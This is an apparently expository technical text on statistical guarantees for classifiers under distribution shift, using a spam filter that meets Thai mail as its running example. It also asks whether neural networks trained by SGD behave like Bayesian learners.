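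An input with a very large ratio can make the interval infinite. Suppose the company uses 1,000 held-out March messages to predict how long staff will take to answer each April message. Probably none of the 1,000 is an invoice from the supplier, so their weights add up to about 900. A new invoice has a weight of 500, which is 36% of the total. The March messages make up only the other 64%, so no finite interval can reach 90%. An infinite interval is unhelpful, but it correctly shows that the data are inadequate, whereas the importance-weighted estimate in the same situation was zero, with no sign that it was unreliable.

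The 90% is an average over new inputs and over the held-out sets the company might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that even without a shift, about half of all large held-out sets produce intervals that fall short of the target level. To guarantee that level for the intervals actually in use, the company has to aim slightly higher, by a margin that depends on the effective sample size. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the old data and about 1% of the new, a ratio of about 21. Under a bound based on the largest ratio, 10,000 examples would count as fewer than 500. For 95% intervals, Pournaderi can instead use the average ratio over the 5% of new inputs where it is highest. That average is 5.2, so the 10,000 examples count as about 1,900.

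Estimated ratios that average to 1 under $P$ are the correct ratios for some other distribution $\hat Q$. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) uses this to show that coverage, the probability that the interval contains the right answer, falls by at most the total variation distance between $Q$ and $\hat Q$. That distance is half the average absolute error of the estimated ratios, $\tfrac12 E_P|\hat w - w|$. If the company thought that invoices made up 5% of April's mail instead of 10%, its 90% intervals would still have at least 85% coverage. But the company can't calculate this loss without knowing the true ratios.

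Estimated ratios can work better than the true ones. Suppose the 10,000 held-out messages include four of the supplier's invoices instead of the expected two. With the true ratios, invoices get 18% of the total weight, although they make up only 10% of April's mail. If the company instead estimates the ratio from the number of invoices in the held-out set, invoices get exactly 10%. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that this effect can reduce the variance in large samples when the ratio has a known form with a few unknown parameters. The paper also shows that the error in coverage shrinks at the usual rate, $1/\sqrt n$, only if $d_2$ is finite. With heavier-tailed ratios, halving the error can take eight times as much data rather than four times as much.

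### What unlabelled data can check

The company can easily collect April messages without labelling them. How far they help depends on the assumption.

**$P$ covers everything $Q$ can produce.** Unlabelled messages can cast doubt on this. If a tenth of April's mail is in Thai and none of the 10,000 March messages was, Thai mail made up at most about 0.03% of $P$, with 95% confidence. The average ratio for Thai mail is therefore at least about 330, and it could be infinite. If instead every message in a sample of 10,000 from April belongs to a kind the company saw in March, other kinds probably make up at most 0.03% of April's mail. Even if the filter misclassified all mail of those other kinds, its error would rise by at most 0.0003.

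**The ratios are bounded and known.** Unlabelled samples from both months can give a range for the ratio of a named subgroup's share in April to its share in March. With two invoices among 10,000 messages in March and 1,000 among 10,000 in April, a 95% range is about 140 to 4,100. The samples can't rule out a larger ratio in a subgroup nobody has thought to count. Pournaderi warns that the largest ratio in a sample is not a certified maximum. Redko and colleagues report that the total variation distance also can't be estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions.

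**Nobody picks inputs because the model fails on them.** The ratio bound doesn't need this assumption as long as the limit on the ratios holds. A spammer who knew all the filter's mistakes, but couldn't make any message more than 100 times likelier, could raise its error to at most 3%. But a real spammer can find one message that gets through and send it a million times, so no realistic limit on the ratios would hold. Weighted conformal prediction is stricter, since its standard version requires a new distribution that doesn't depend on the data already drawn, according to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024). Unlabelled messages might reveal a flood of near-identical mail, but they wouldn't show whether the filter misclassifies it.

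**The correct labels stay the same.** You can't check this assumption with unlabelled data, because if the company starts to count newsletters as spam, the messages look exactly as they did before. Kouw and Loog note that the assumption holds when the two samples come from the same population and differ only in how they were selected, as long as the selection depends only on the inputs. That would be the case if March's test had just included too few invoices.

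Labelling even a few hundred April messages avoids most of these problems. If the filter makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen ones, the company can be 95% confident that the filter's April error rate is at most 1%, without using the ratios or the March labels.

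## What assumptions give a bound on inputs the test never covered?

The company can label a few hundred April messages only after they arrive. Before the Bangkok office opens, it has no Thai mail, and it cannot estimate performance on Thai mail by reweighting its March results, because a message with probability zero in March has no finite density ratio. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this lack of coverage as typical of many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

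### Why the test leaves the odds unchanged

Take two possible targets that agree on every English message. Under $f_1$ the filter is right about all Thai mail, and under $f_2$ it is wrong about all of it. Every labelled message the company has is in English, so both targets give the data the same probability (provided that the choice of messages does not depend on the target). Bayes' theorem then gives

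$$\frac{\Pr(f_1 \mid \text{data})}{\Pr(f_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{data} \mid f_1)}{\Pr(\text{data} \mid f_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(f_1)}{\Pr(f_2)} = \frac{\Pr(f_1)}{\Pr(f_2)}.$$

If the company thought $f_1$ three times as likely as $f_2$ before the test, it should still think so after any number of correct answers. In the coin-flip example, twenty correct answers overcame odds of a million to one because the two hypotheses made different predictions about the tested inputs.

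Confidence bounds have the same problem. The filter's error on Thai mail is 0 under $f_1$ and 1 under $f_2$. A bound that holds with 95% confidence under $f_2$ must equal 1 in at least 95% of tests. The test results have the same distribution under $f_1$, so the bound equals 1 just as often, even though the filter then makes no mistakes on Thai mail.

If a tenth of April's mail is in Thai and the rest has the same mix as in March, the company can still bound its error rate by counting every Thai message as an error. With an error bound of 0.0003 for March, the bound for April is $0.9 \times 0.0003 + 0.1$, or about 0.1003. To lower the 0.1 term, the company needs an assumption that excludes targets like $f_2$. Kouw and Loog make a similar point about methods that adapt a classifier to new data without labels. Each method relies on some condition, so each fails in some setting.

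### Smoothness

Suppose the filter gives each message a probability of being spam, and the target is the share of employees who would call it spam. Let $g(x) = |h(x) - f(x)|$ be the gap between them. If the gap changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then at distance $r$ from a tested input $x$ with gap $e$, a new input $x'$ satisfies

$$g(x') \le e + Lr.$$

With $L = 2$ and $e = 0.05$, the bound is 0.25 at distance 0.1 and 1.05 at distance 0.5. The gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is useless at distances of 0.475 or more.

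A similar bound holds for averages. If moving inputs an average distance of $W$ turns $P$ into $Q$, the average gap rises by at most $LW$. The smallest such $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, and Redko and colleagues survey several bounds that use it.

For a filter that outputs only "spam" or "not spam", the gap jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between the labels, so the usual replacement is a margin assumption. In the definition given by Redko and colleagues, a rule has margin $\gamma$ if it assigns only one label within each ball of radius $\gamma$ that has positive probability. If the model and the target both have this property, a correct answer on a tested message guarantees correct answers on all messages less than $2\gamma$ away. A weaker version allows exceptions for a small share of inputs.

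The company can study how quickly its filter's output changes, but it needs labels to do the same for the target. Labelled messages can refute a proposed value of $L$, but they can't confirm one for regions without labels. For instance, two tested messages 0.1 apart with gaps of 0.05 and 0.45 rule out any $L$ below 4.

How one measures distance also matters. An English invoice and its Thai translation share almost no characters, but a measure based on meaning might place them close together. Assuming that the gap varies smoothly with meaning is then a substantial assumption about spam in both languages.

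Even a correct value of $L$ may not help when inputs have many features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any feature. With ten features, it takes $5^{10}$ tests, or almost ten million, to put every possible input within 0.1 of a tested one. With twenty features, it takes about 95 trillion.

### A model that works on both distributions

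Another approach is to assume that some model does well on both the old inputs and the new ones. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) motivates this with a spam filter that moves from one group of users to a new user. The new user gets different mail from the group but mostly agrees with them about what is spam.

Let $H$ be a class of models that contains the company's filter. Two quantities determine the bound:

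$$\Delta = \max_{h_1, h_2 \in H} \left| \Pr\nolimits_Q(h_1 \ne h_2) - \Pr\nolimits_P(h_1 \ne h_2) \right|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H} \left[ e_P(h') + e_Q(h') \right].$$

The divergence $\Delta$ is the largest change in how often two models from the class disagree. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single model in the class achieves on the two distributions. For every model $h$ in the class,

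$$e_Q(h) \le e_P(h) + \Delta + \lambda.$$

To prove this, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ errs on an input from $Q$, either $h^*$ errs too or the two models disagree. So $e_Q(h)$ is at most $e_Q(h^*)$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree under $Q$. That rate is at most $\Delta$ higher than their disagreement rate under $P$. The models disagree only if one of them errs, so their disagreement rate under $P$ is at most $e_P(h) + e_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

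The bound can be useful even if no input appears in both distributions. Suppose March messages are equally likely to have any even length from 2 to 2,000 characters, and April messages any odd length from 1 to 1,999. The total variation distance is 1, and the density ratio is infinite. Let $H$ contain the rules "spam if longer than $t$ characters". Two such rules disagree on the lengths between their thresholds, and any range of lengths contains almost as many odd numbers as even ones, so $\Delta$ is only 0.001. If messages over 1,000 characters are spam in both months, $\lambda$ is zero. A rule in $H$ that makes no mistakes on March mail is then wrong about at most one in 1,000 April messages.

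But suppose that among odd lengths, the short messages are spam and the long ones are not. The rule "spam if longer than 1,000" is still perfect in March but wrong about every April message. The unlabelled messages look the same as before and $\Delta$ is still 0.001, but $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to about 1.

The company can estimate $\Delta$ from unlabelled messages. It looks for a pair of models whose disagreements separate the two months' messages as well as possible. Ben-David and colleagues add a term for sampling error. If the class has VC dimension $V$ and there are $u$ unlabelled messages from each month, the term is

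$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2u) + \ln(2/\delta)}{u}}.$$

This comes to about 0.6 with 10,000 messages a month and 0.07 with a million for the ten-feature filter, which has a VC dimension of 11. Finding the best pair is also computationally intractable for most classes. A search that misses it will underestimate $\Delta$, so a practical search can make a bad shift look safe.

The joint error $\lambda$ is a bigger problem because estimating it takes labels from $Q$. A company that has those labels can measure its filter's error on $Q$ directly, so it needs the bound most when it has no labels from $Q$ and has to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

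The bound can also be loose when there is no shift. Suppose the best model in the class has an error of 0.1 on $P$, and $Q$ is the same distribution. Then $\Delta$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, so the bound for this model is 0.3, three times its true error. Redko and colleagues compare this bound with a 2009 bound by Mansour and colleagues, which gives the true error of 0.1.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

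Without labels from $Q$, a learner needs both a small divergence and a small joint error, even under covariate shift. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove this for learners that see labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$. If only one condition is guaranteed, then for every learner there is a target on which the learner's error on $Q$ is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, however many examples it sees.

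The odd-length messages show why a small divergence is not enough. A small $\lambda$ is not enough either. Suppose every March message has at most 500 characters and none is spam, and a new client then sends only messages of exactly 800 characters. The true rule might be "spam if longer than 700" or "spam if longer than 900". Both rules are in the class and fit all the March data, so $\lambda$ is zero whichever is true, but $\Delta$ is 1. However the learner classifies the new messages, its error rates under the two rules add up to 1. So under at least one of the rules, the learner has a probability of at least 1/2 of having an error rate of 1/2 or more.

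The theorems are about learners, but an evaluator has the same difficulty. Someone who tests a finished filter on March mail and then looks at the client's unlabelled messages cannot tell which rule is true.

Covariate shift, the assumption that correct labels never change, can be weaker than it sounds. It holds automatically when the two distributions share no inputs, because no message appears in both months with different labels. Redko and colleagues note that it is also redundant when the divergence and joint error are both small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows that some pairs of tasks look identical to the learner, yet training on reweighted data greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

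Even under stronger assumptions, learning can require an impractical amount of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even when the distributions are closely related and the target belongs to a small class, the amount of data a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings most of that data can be unlabelled inputs from $Q$, which are usually much easier to collect than labelled ones.

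Many methods try to lower the divergence by converting inputs into features that have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which a learner matches these distributions and has low error on $P$, but still fails on $Q$. Suppose March messages have 1 to 1,000 characters and the long ones are spam, while April messages have 1,001 to 2,000 and the short ones are spam. Subtracting 1,000 from April's lengths gives both months the same distribution of features, but a rule that classifies every March message correctly then misclassifies every April message.

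Kouw and Loog report that a bound is possible if some feature has the same distribution in both months among spam, and also among other mail. A count of suspicious links might qualify, if Thai spam contains as many as English spam does. Checking that would again require labelled Thai messages.

### Disagreement with a single model

The divergence $\Delta$ depends on the worst pair of models in the class, although the company uses only one filter, $h$. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) keeps $h$ fixed and searches for one other model, a critic, that agrees with $h$ as much as possible on inputs from $P$ and disagrees as much as possible on inputs from $Q$.

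The filter's error is its rate of disagreement with the target. If the target's disagreement with $h$ rises from $P$ to $Q$ by no more than the critic's does, then

$$e_Q(h) \le e_P(h) + \Pr\nolimits_Q(h \ne c) - \Pr\nolimits_P(h \ne c),$$

where $c$ is the critic. For April mail that is one-tenth Thai, a critic that copies the filter in English and contradicts it in Thai adds 0.1 to the March error. This is the same as counting all Thai mail as errors. A smaller class of critics might contain no such model, and the bound would then be lower.

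Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critics to simple rules that use the features a neural network has already learned. The company has to assume that the target is no worse than the worst critic, which it can't check without labels from $Q$, but it doesn't have to know the target or assume that it belongs to the class. They report that the condition almost always held on the shifted datasets they tried. This is evidence about those kinds of shift, but the equal-likelihood argument still applies to any other.

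### Bounds for the Gibbs classifier

Another family of bounds, PAC-Bayes, applies to a probability distribution $\rho$ over models. The Gibbs classifier draws a model from $\rho$ for each input and uses its answer. Unlike the earlier results for the Gibbs learner, these bounds do not need a correct prior, and $\rho$ can be any distribution, including one a developer chose after seeing the training data.

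A prior $\pi$ still appears, because the guarantee has to allow for that choice. A theorem by Catoni, which Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, use as their starting point, bounds the Gibbs classifier's average error $e_P(\rho)$ in terms of its error on $m$ training examples. For any fixed $\omega > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\rho$ satisfies

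$$e_P(\rho) \le \frac{\omega}{1 - e^{-\omega}} \left[ \hat e_P(\rho) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m\omega} \right].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ measures how much $\rho$ differs from the prior $\pi$. The developer must choose the prior before seeing the data, but a poor choice only makes the bound looser. With 10,000 examples, a training error of 2%, $\omega = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a divergence of 100 gives a bound of 0.048, and a divergence of 1,000 gives 0.19.

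To extend this to a new distribution, Germain and colleagues split the error into two parts. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the models is wrong about some message. Two models drawn at random disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$ and are both wrong with probability $p^2$. Since $p = p(1-p) + p^2$, the average error is half the disagreement rate plus the rate at which both are wrong:

$$e_P(\rho) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{dis}_P + \mathrm{joint}_P.$$

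Measuring disagreement takes no labels, so the company can do it on new messages. The first of the paper's two bounds compares each part across the distributions:

$$e_Q(\rho) \le e_P(\rho) + \tfrac12\left|\mathrm{dis}_Q - \mathrm{dis}_P\right| + \left|\mathrm{joint}_Q - \mathrm{joint}_P\right|.$$

The divergence term in Germain and colleagues' bound is an average over models drawn from $\rho$, so it is never larger than the worst-case $\Delta$. But estimating the last term again requires labels from $Q$. Germain and colleagues say that in practice they assume this term is small and neglect it.

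The second bound measures disagreement directly on $Q$ and uses density ratios only for the joint error. In its simplest form, with $B$ the largest ratio on the support of $P$, it is

$$e_Q(\rho) \le \tfrac12\,\mathrm{dis}_Q + B \cdot \mathrm{joint}_P + \eta.$$

The term $\eta$ is the probability under $Q$ of the region outside the support of $P$, multiplied by the highest error of any model in the class on that region. When $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the bound equals the true error. Another version replaces $B \cdot \mathrm{joint}_P$ with $\sqrt{d_2 \cdot \mathrm{joint}_P}$, where $d_2$ is the average squared ratio from the section on reweighting. This version can give a finite bound even when the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

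Suppose 2% of the models are wrong about each March message, but a different 2% each time. The average error is 2%, while two random models are both wrong only 0.04% of the time. In April a tenth of the mail is in Thai, some English messages are up to 100 times likelier than before, and the models disagree about 5% of all messages. The bound is

$$0.025 + 100 \times 0.0004 + 0.1 = 0.165.$$

Multiplying the March error by 100 would have given a bound of 2, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The improvement comes from the low joint error, so it disappears if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

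Thai mail contributes its full share of 0.1 to $\eta$ unless the company can show that no model in the class gets all of it wrong. Low disagreement between the models doesn't show this, because if every model labels all Thai mail "not spam", they never disagree about it but could all be wrong about every Thai spam message. For the Bangkok office, where all the mail is in Thai, $\eta$ could be 1.

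Germain and colleagues define the support over pairs of input and label. If the company starts to count newsletters as spam, the pair "newsletter, spam" is new, and its share of April's mail goes into $\eta$. The second bound therefore allows for changed labels as well as new inputs. But the company can't estimate $B$ or $\eta$ from unlabelled mail without a further assumption such as covariate shift, and even then the density ratios are hard to estimate. In their learning algorithm, Germain and colleagues treat the ratio term as a setting to tune and assume that $\eta$ is small.

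If a company lets the models vote instead, the majority vote's error is at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier, because at least half the models are wrong whenever the majority vote is wrong. In the example, the vote's error is at most 0.33.

### Testing many environments

So far the test has covered one environment, a single company's mail in March. If the company has many offices, it can treat each office as one draw from a larger population of offices. Suppose it picks 30 at random, tests the filter on 300 messages from each, and sees no mistakes. The earlier formula for a test without mistakes, with offices in place of messages, limits the proportion $q$ of offices that would fail such a test:

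$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

With 95% confidence, at most 9.5% of offices would fail. Testing a million messages from each office would make each office's result more precise, but the sample would still contain only 30 offices. To lower the bound to 1%, the company would need to test about 300 offices and find no failures.

This bound covers inputs that no test included. The 9.5% still applies if a new office receives mail in a language that none of the 30 offices used, provided that the new office comes from the same population. The bound now assumes that offices, rather than messages, are drawn independently.

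Sometimes the company can make that assumption true by design. Suppose it has 60 offices and draws 30 of them at random to test. If five of the 60 would fail, the chance of missing all five is about 2.6%, and if four would fail, it is about 5.6%. If all 30 tested offices pass, the company can therefore be 95% confident that at most four of the other 30 would fail. If it had tested the 30 European offices because they were convenient, the calculation would not apply to Bangkok.

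In practice, test environments are rarely drawn at random. A developer who tests a model in ten languages has usually chosen the ten with the most data. The model may perform better in those than in the rest, and adding test examples in the same ten languages won't reveal the difference.

The company may also want to combine filters from different offices. Redko and colleagues describe a 2008 result by Mansour and colleagues on mixtures of known distributions. Suppose one office receives only spam and its filter labels everything "spam", while another receives no spam and its filter labels everything "not spam". Each filter makes no errors on its own office's mail. On an equal mixture of their mail, any fixed weighted average of the two has an error of 1/2. If the weights for each message depend on how likely that message is at each office, the combined filter's error is no higher than the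 larger of the two filters' errors. This bound applies only to mail that some office already receives.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

The company could also avoid the problem by having the filter pass Thai messages to an employee. Suppose Thai mail makes up a tenth of April's messages and a language detector catches 99% of it. If the English mail has the same mix as in March, the filter's mistakes on the mail it handles are at most $0.9 \times 0.0003 + 0.1 \times 0.01$, or about 0.0013, of all messages. The company can test the detector on any collection of Thai text, without knowing which messages are spam. But it has to anticipate Thai mail, and the employee has to read a tenth of the messages.

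*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that doesn't need a list of unfamiliar categories. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs that can come from anywhere, even from an adversary who knows the method. It picks a model $h$ that fits the training labels, then searches the class of models for another that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It leaves unlabelled the new inputs where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such model.

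If the target belongs to the class, the search includes it. The target agrees with $h$ on the training inputs, so when the search ends it can disagree with $h$ on only a few of the remaining inputs. The learner therefore makes few mistakes on the inputs it labels, whatever their source. It also refuses few inputs from $P$. Both rates are at most about $\sqrt{V/m}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $V$ is the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 11 and 11,000 examples, that is 0.03 before those factors. The bound of Haussler and colleagues is 0.001, but it requires a correct prior and new inputs from $P$.

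With the threshold rules, the method would refuse to classify the client's 800-character messages, because some rules that fit the March data label them spam and others don't. It would classify nearly all the odd-length messages, because the rules that fit the even lengths give each of them the same label. Those labels are correct if the true rule is a threshold. If short odd-length messages are spam, the true rule is not a threshold, and the method would classify almost all of April's mail and get it wrong.

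The learner may also refuse many inputs from $Q$, because the guarantee bounds its refusal rate there only by its refusal rate on $P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. In Bangkok it might refuse every input. Refusals by a spam filter only create work, but a system that has to act at once, such as the controller of a moving car, may have no safe way to refuse.

Searching a class for models that disagree can take impractically long. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) instead lets the learner accept or reject the new distribution as a whole. The learner compares unlabelled samples from $P$ and $Q$, for example by checking that their averages and correlations match. It must accept if the two distributions are identical, and whenever it accepts, its model must have low error on $Q$. The paper gives efficient algorithms for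 several classes, including rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, when the inputs from $P$ follow a bell curve in every direction or are uniformly random strings of bits. The strongest guarantees assume that one rule in the class is correct on both distributions. Without that assumption, the bound again includes the joint error $\lambda$.

The early tests could reject a distribution because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept moderate shifts, and efficient algorithms that reject individual inputs instead of whole distributions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to some neural networks that predict numbers. Its fastest algorithm covers networks with a single hidden layer and requires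 training inputs that are bounded and meet a further condition on their distribution.

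## Do the results for ideal learners apply to trained neural networks?

The efficient algorithms with guarantees under shift cover fairly simple models, but a company today would probably use a neural network for its spam filter. A network computes its output from the input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually start with random weights and train the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of examples.

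SGD doesn't explicitly use a prior or a posterior. The theorems about Bayes-optimal and Gibbs learners would still apply to the networks it trains if training were equivalent to sampling from a posterior, or averaging over one, and if the prior were correct. Small experiments give fairly good evidence that training resembles posterior sampling, but there is little reason to think the prior is correct.

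### Guessing the weights

Choosing a network's weights at random defines a prior over models, in which each model's probability is the share of weight settings that produce it. If the labels contain no noise, a Gibbs learner can use a method called guess and check, which repeatedly draws random weights until the network fits the training data.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, compared random networks that fit the training images with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, to distinguish two classes of images from either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). There were between 2 and 32 training images and 10,000 test images. A network of this size can fit all the training images and still misclassify every test image, yet the random networks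 did about as well on the test as those trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't.

The result depends on comparing networks with similar training losses. A network can label an image correctly with more or less confidence, and the loss reflects this. Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights and compared only networks with similar losses. Without this grouping, SGD did much better, because most of the random networks had higher losses. The ungrouped comparison is the relevant one for a Gibbs learner that accepts any network with the right training labels. The experiment therefore supports a resemblance only between SGD and a stricter learner that also requires a low loss.

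### Comparing the functions that training finds

Two learners can have the same error rate and make different mistakes. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, therefore compared how often each learner finds each particular function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times, from different random weights, to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions.

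One study compared networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a million samples from an approximate posterior. The approximation, a Gaussian process, describes networks with random weights and becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. The average error was 1.61% for the posterior samples and 1.88% for SGD. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 99.96% of the posterior samples and 97.70% of the SGD runs. For each method, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the results. A 2018 paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, had reported a similar match on a small artificial problem.

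The match was much worse when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. SGD then had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the posterior samples, and the functions that both methods found made up only 24.3% of the SGD results. Changing the batch size also affected the error. With Adam, a variant of SGD, it rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size went from 32 to 512, even though the prior and the data were the same. Mingard and colleagues describe the posterior as the main influence on what SGD finds and training settings as a secondary one.

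### Does the match depend on the amount of data?

Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether random networks do as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guess and check did worse than SGD with at most 32 training examples, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a method from molecular physics, and found that typical networks with low training loss often matched or beat networks trained with SGD.

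Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between. Guess and check would take far too long with hundreds of images and ten classes, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the weight settings and becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. This let them estimate how many weight settings produce each combination, including very rare ones. Every weight was either 1 or −1, and the main network had about 76,000 of them. The table gives the main network's test accuracy, in per cent, when it fits all the training images. Full-batch descent uses all the training images at every step.

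| Dataset | Training images | Typical random network | SGD | Full-batch descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 |

The advantage of training with SGD over random sampling mostly shrinks with more data. One reason is that each new training image rules out the weight settings that misclassify it, so inaccurate networks are eliminated fastest. But the advantage remains at 600 images, and on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) it grew slightly between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues caution that they did not aim to model large-scale training and that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones.

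Random networks perform well partly because of their architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' result replicates with a different loss function, but not with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. In ordinary architectures, most random weight settings produce simple functions, so the prior favours simple targets, much like the prior Lattimore and Hutter proposed.

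### Bounds for networks that fit their data exactly

A preference for simple functions leads to a bound on the error of guess and check. Pakman and colleagues trace this bound to 2024 papers by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. If a single random network computes the target with probability $p$, the learner needs at most about $1/p$ guesses on average, because it stops at the first network that fits the data.

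Imagine writing down the first $K$ guesses before seeing the data. A guess with an i.i.d. error above $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The probability that any such guess on the list fits is therefore at most $K(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every guess on the list that fits the data has

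$$e \le \frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

A list a few times longer than $1/p$ will almost certainly include the guess the learner stops at. If $p = 2^{-1000}$ and there are 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.07. Such a learner could never finish in practice, but the bound doesn't depend on its running time.

The PAC-Bayes theorem from the previous section gives a similar bound on the average error of a Gibbs learner. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between its posterior and its prior is $\ln(1/Z)$, where $Z$ is the share of random networks that fit the training data. With no training errors and a large $\omega$, the bound is approximately

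$$e_P(\rho) \le \frac{\ln(1/Z) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

If the labels are coin flips, $Z$ is typically no larger than $2^{-m}$, so the bound is at least 0.69. With real labels, $Z$ can be far larger, which means the same network can have a good bound on real data and a useless one on random labels.

*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) studies Gibbs learners that fit their training data exactly, and practical approximations to them called Langevin algorithms, which add random noise to gradient descent. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that, with the right amount of noise, the weights become samples from the posterior if the algorithm runs for long enough. The noise in ordinary SGD is stronger in some directions than in others, and Mingard and colleagues note that SGD doesn't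 converge exactly to the posterior.

These bounds do not require a correct prior, but they apply only to error on inputs drawn from the test distribution $P$. The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ depends on that error, so the March data can't rule out a network that fails only on Thai mail.

### What a correct prior would give

With a correct prior, a learner could say something about Thai mail. Let $d$ be all the labelled data, and let $r(x)$ be the total posterior probability of the targets that disagree with the filter $h$ at input $x$:

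$$r(x) = \sum_{f\,:\,f(x) \ne h(x)} \Pr(f \mid d).$$

Suppose $r(x)$ is 0.03 for some Thai message. If the target really comes from the prior, then among all the cases in which the company would have seen the same data, the filter is wrong about this message in 3%. For any new distribution $Q$, the expected error is

$$E[e_Q \mid d] = \sum_x Q(x)\,r(x).$$

The formula works whether or not $P$ and $Q$ share any inputs, and it has no density ratio that could become infinite.

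The formula requires that nobody choose the inputs using knowledge of the target beyond what is in $d$. A spammer who knows the filter and the training data can send the messages with the highest $r(x)$. This raises the error, but the formula accounts for it through $Q$. If the spammer also knows the correct labels and sends only messages that the filter gets wrong, the error is 100% regardless of $r(x)$.

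A company that had the correct prior would use the 10,000 held-out test results just as it would use 10,000 more training examples, by adding them to $d$ and recalculating $r(x)$. The confidence bound would still be valid, but $r(x)$ would already account for all the information in the test results.

Now suppose the prior is wrong. The learner gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that its filter works equally well in Thai, and 1% to the hypothesis that it is wrong about every Thai message, but the filter works in Thai at only half of the companies in this position. The learner's expected error on Thai mail is 1%, while the true average across these companies is 50%. A few labelled Thai messages would correct this, but English ones would leave the learner's probability at 99%, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

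A neural network's prior usually comes from a simple rule, such as drawing each weight from a bell curve. There is no reason to expect such a prior to give the right probability that Thai spam resembles English spam.

### A Bayesian learner that never recovers

A Bayesian learner can fail even on inputs from $P$ and with unlimited data. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct an example in which the prior over classifiers is correct, meaning that each classifier's prior probability is exactly the probability that it is the best one. But Bayes' theorem also requires the probability of the observed labels under each classifier. A common way to compute this is to assume that a classifier is equally likely to make a mistake on every input, which is false in their example.

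In a simplified version, 30% of messages are easy and 70% are hard. One good classifier misclassifies 20% of all messages. There is also an endless list of bad classifiers, which are always right about easy messages but guess almost at random on hard ones, so each misclassifies about 35% of all messages.

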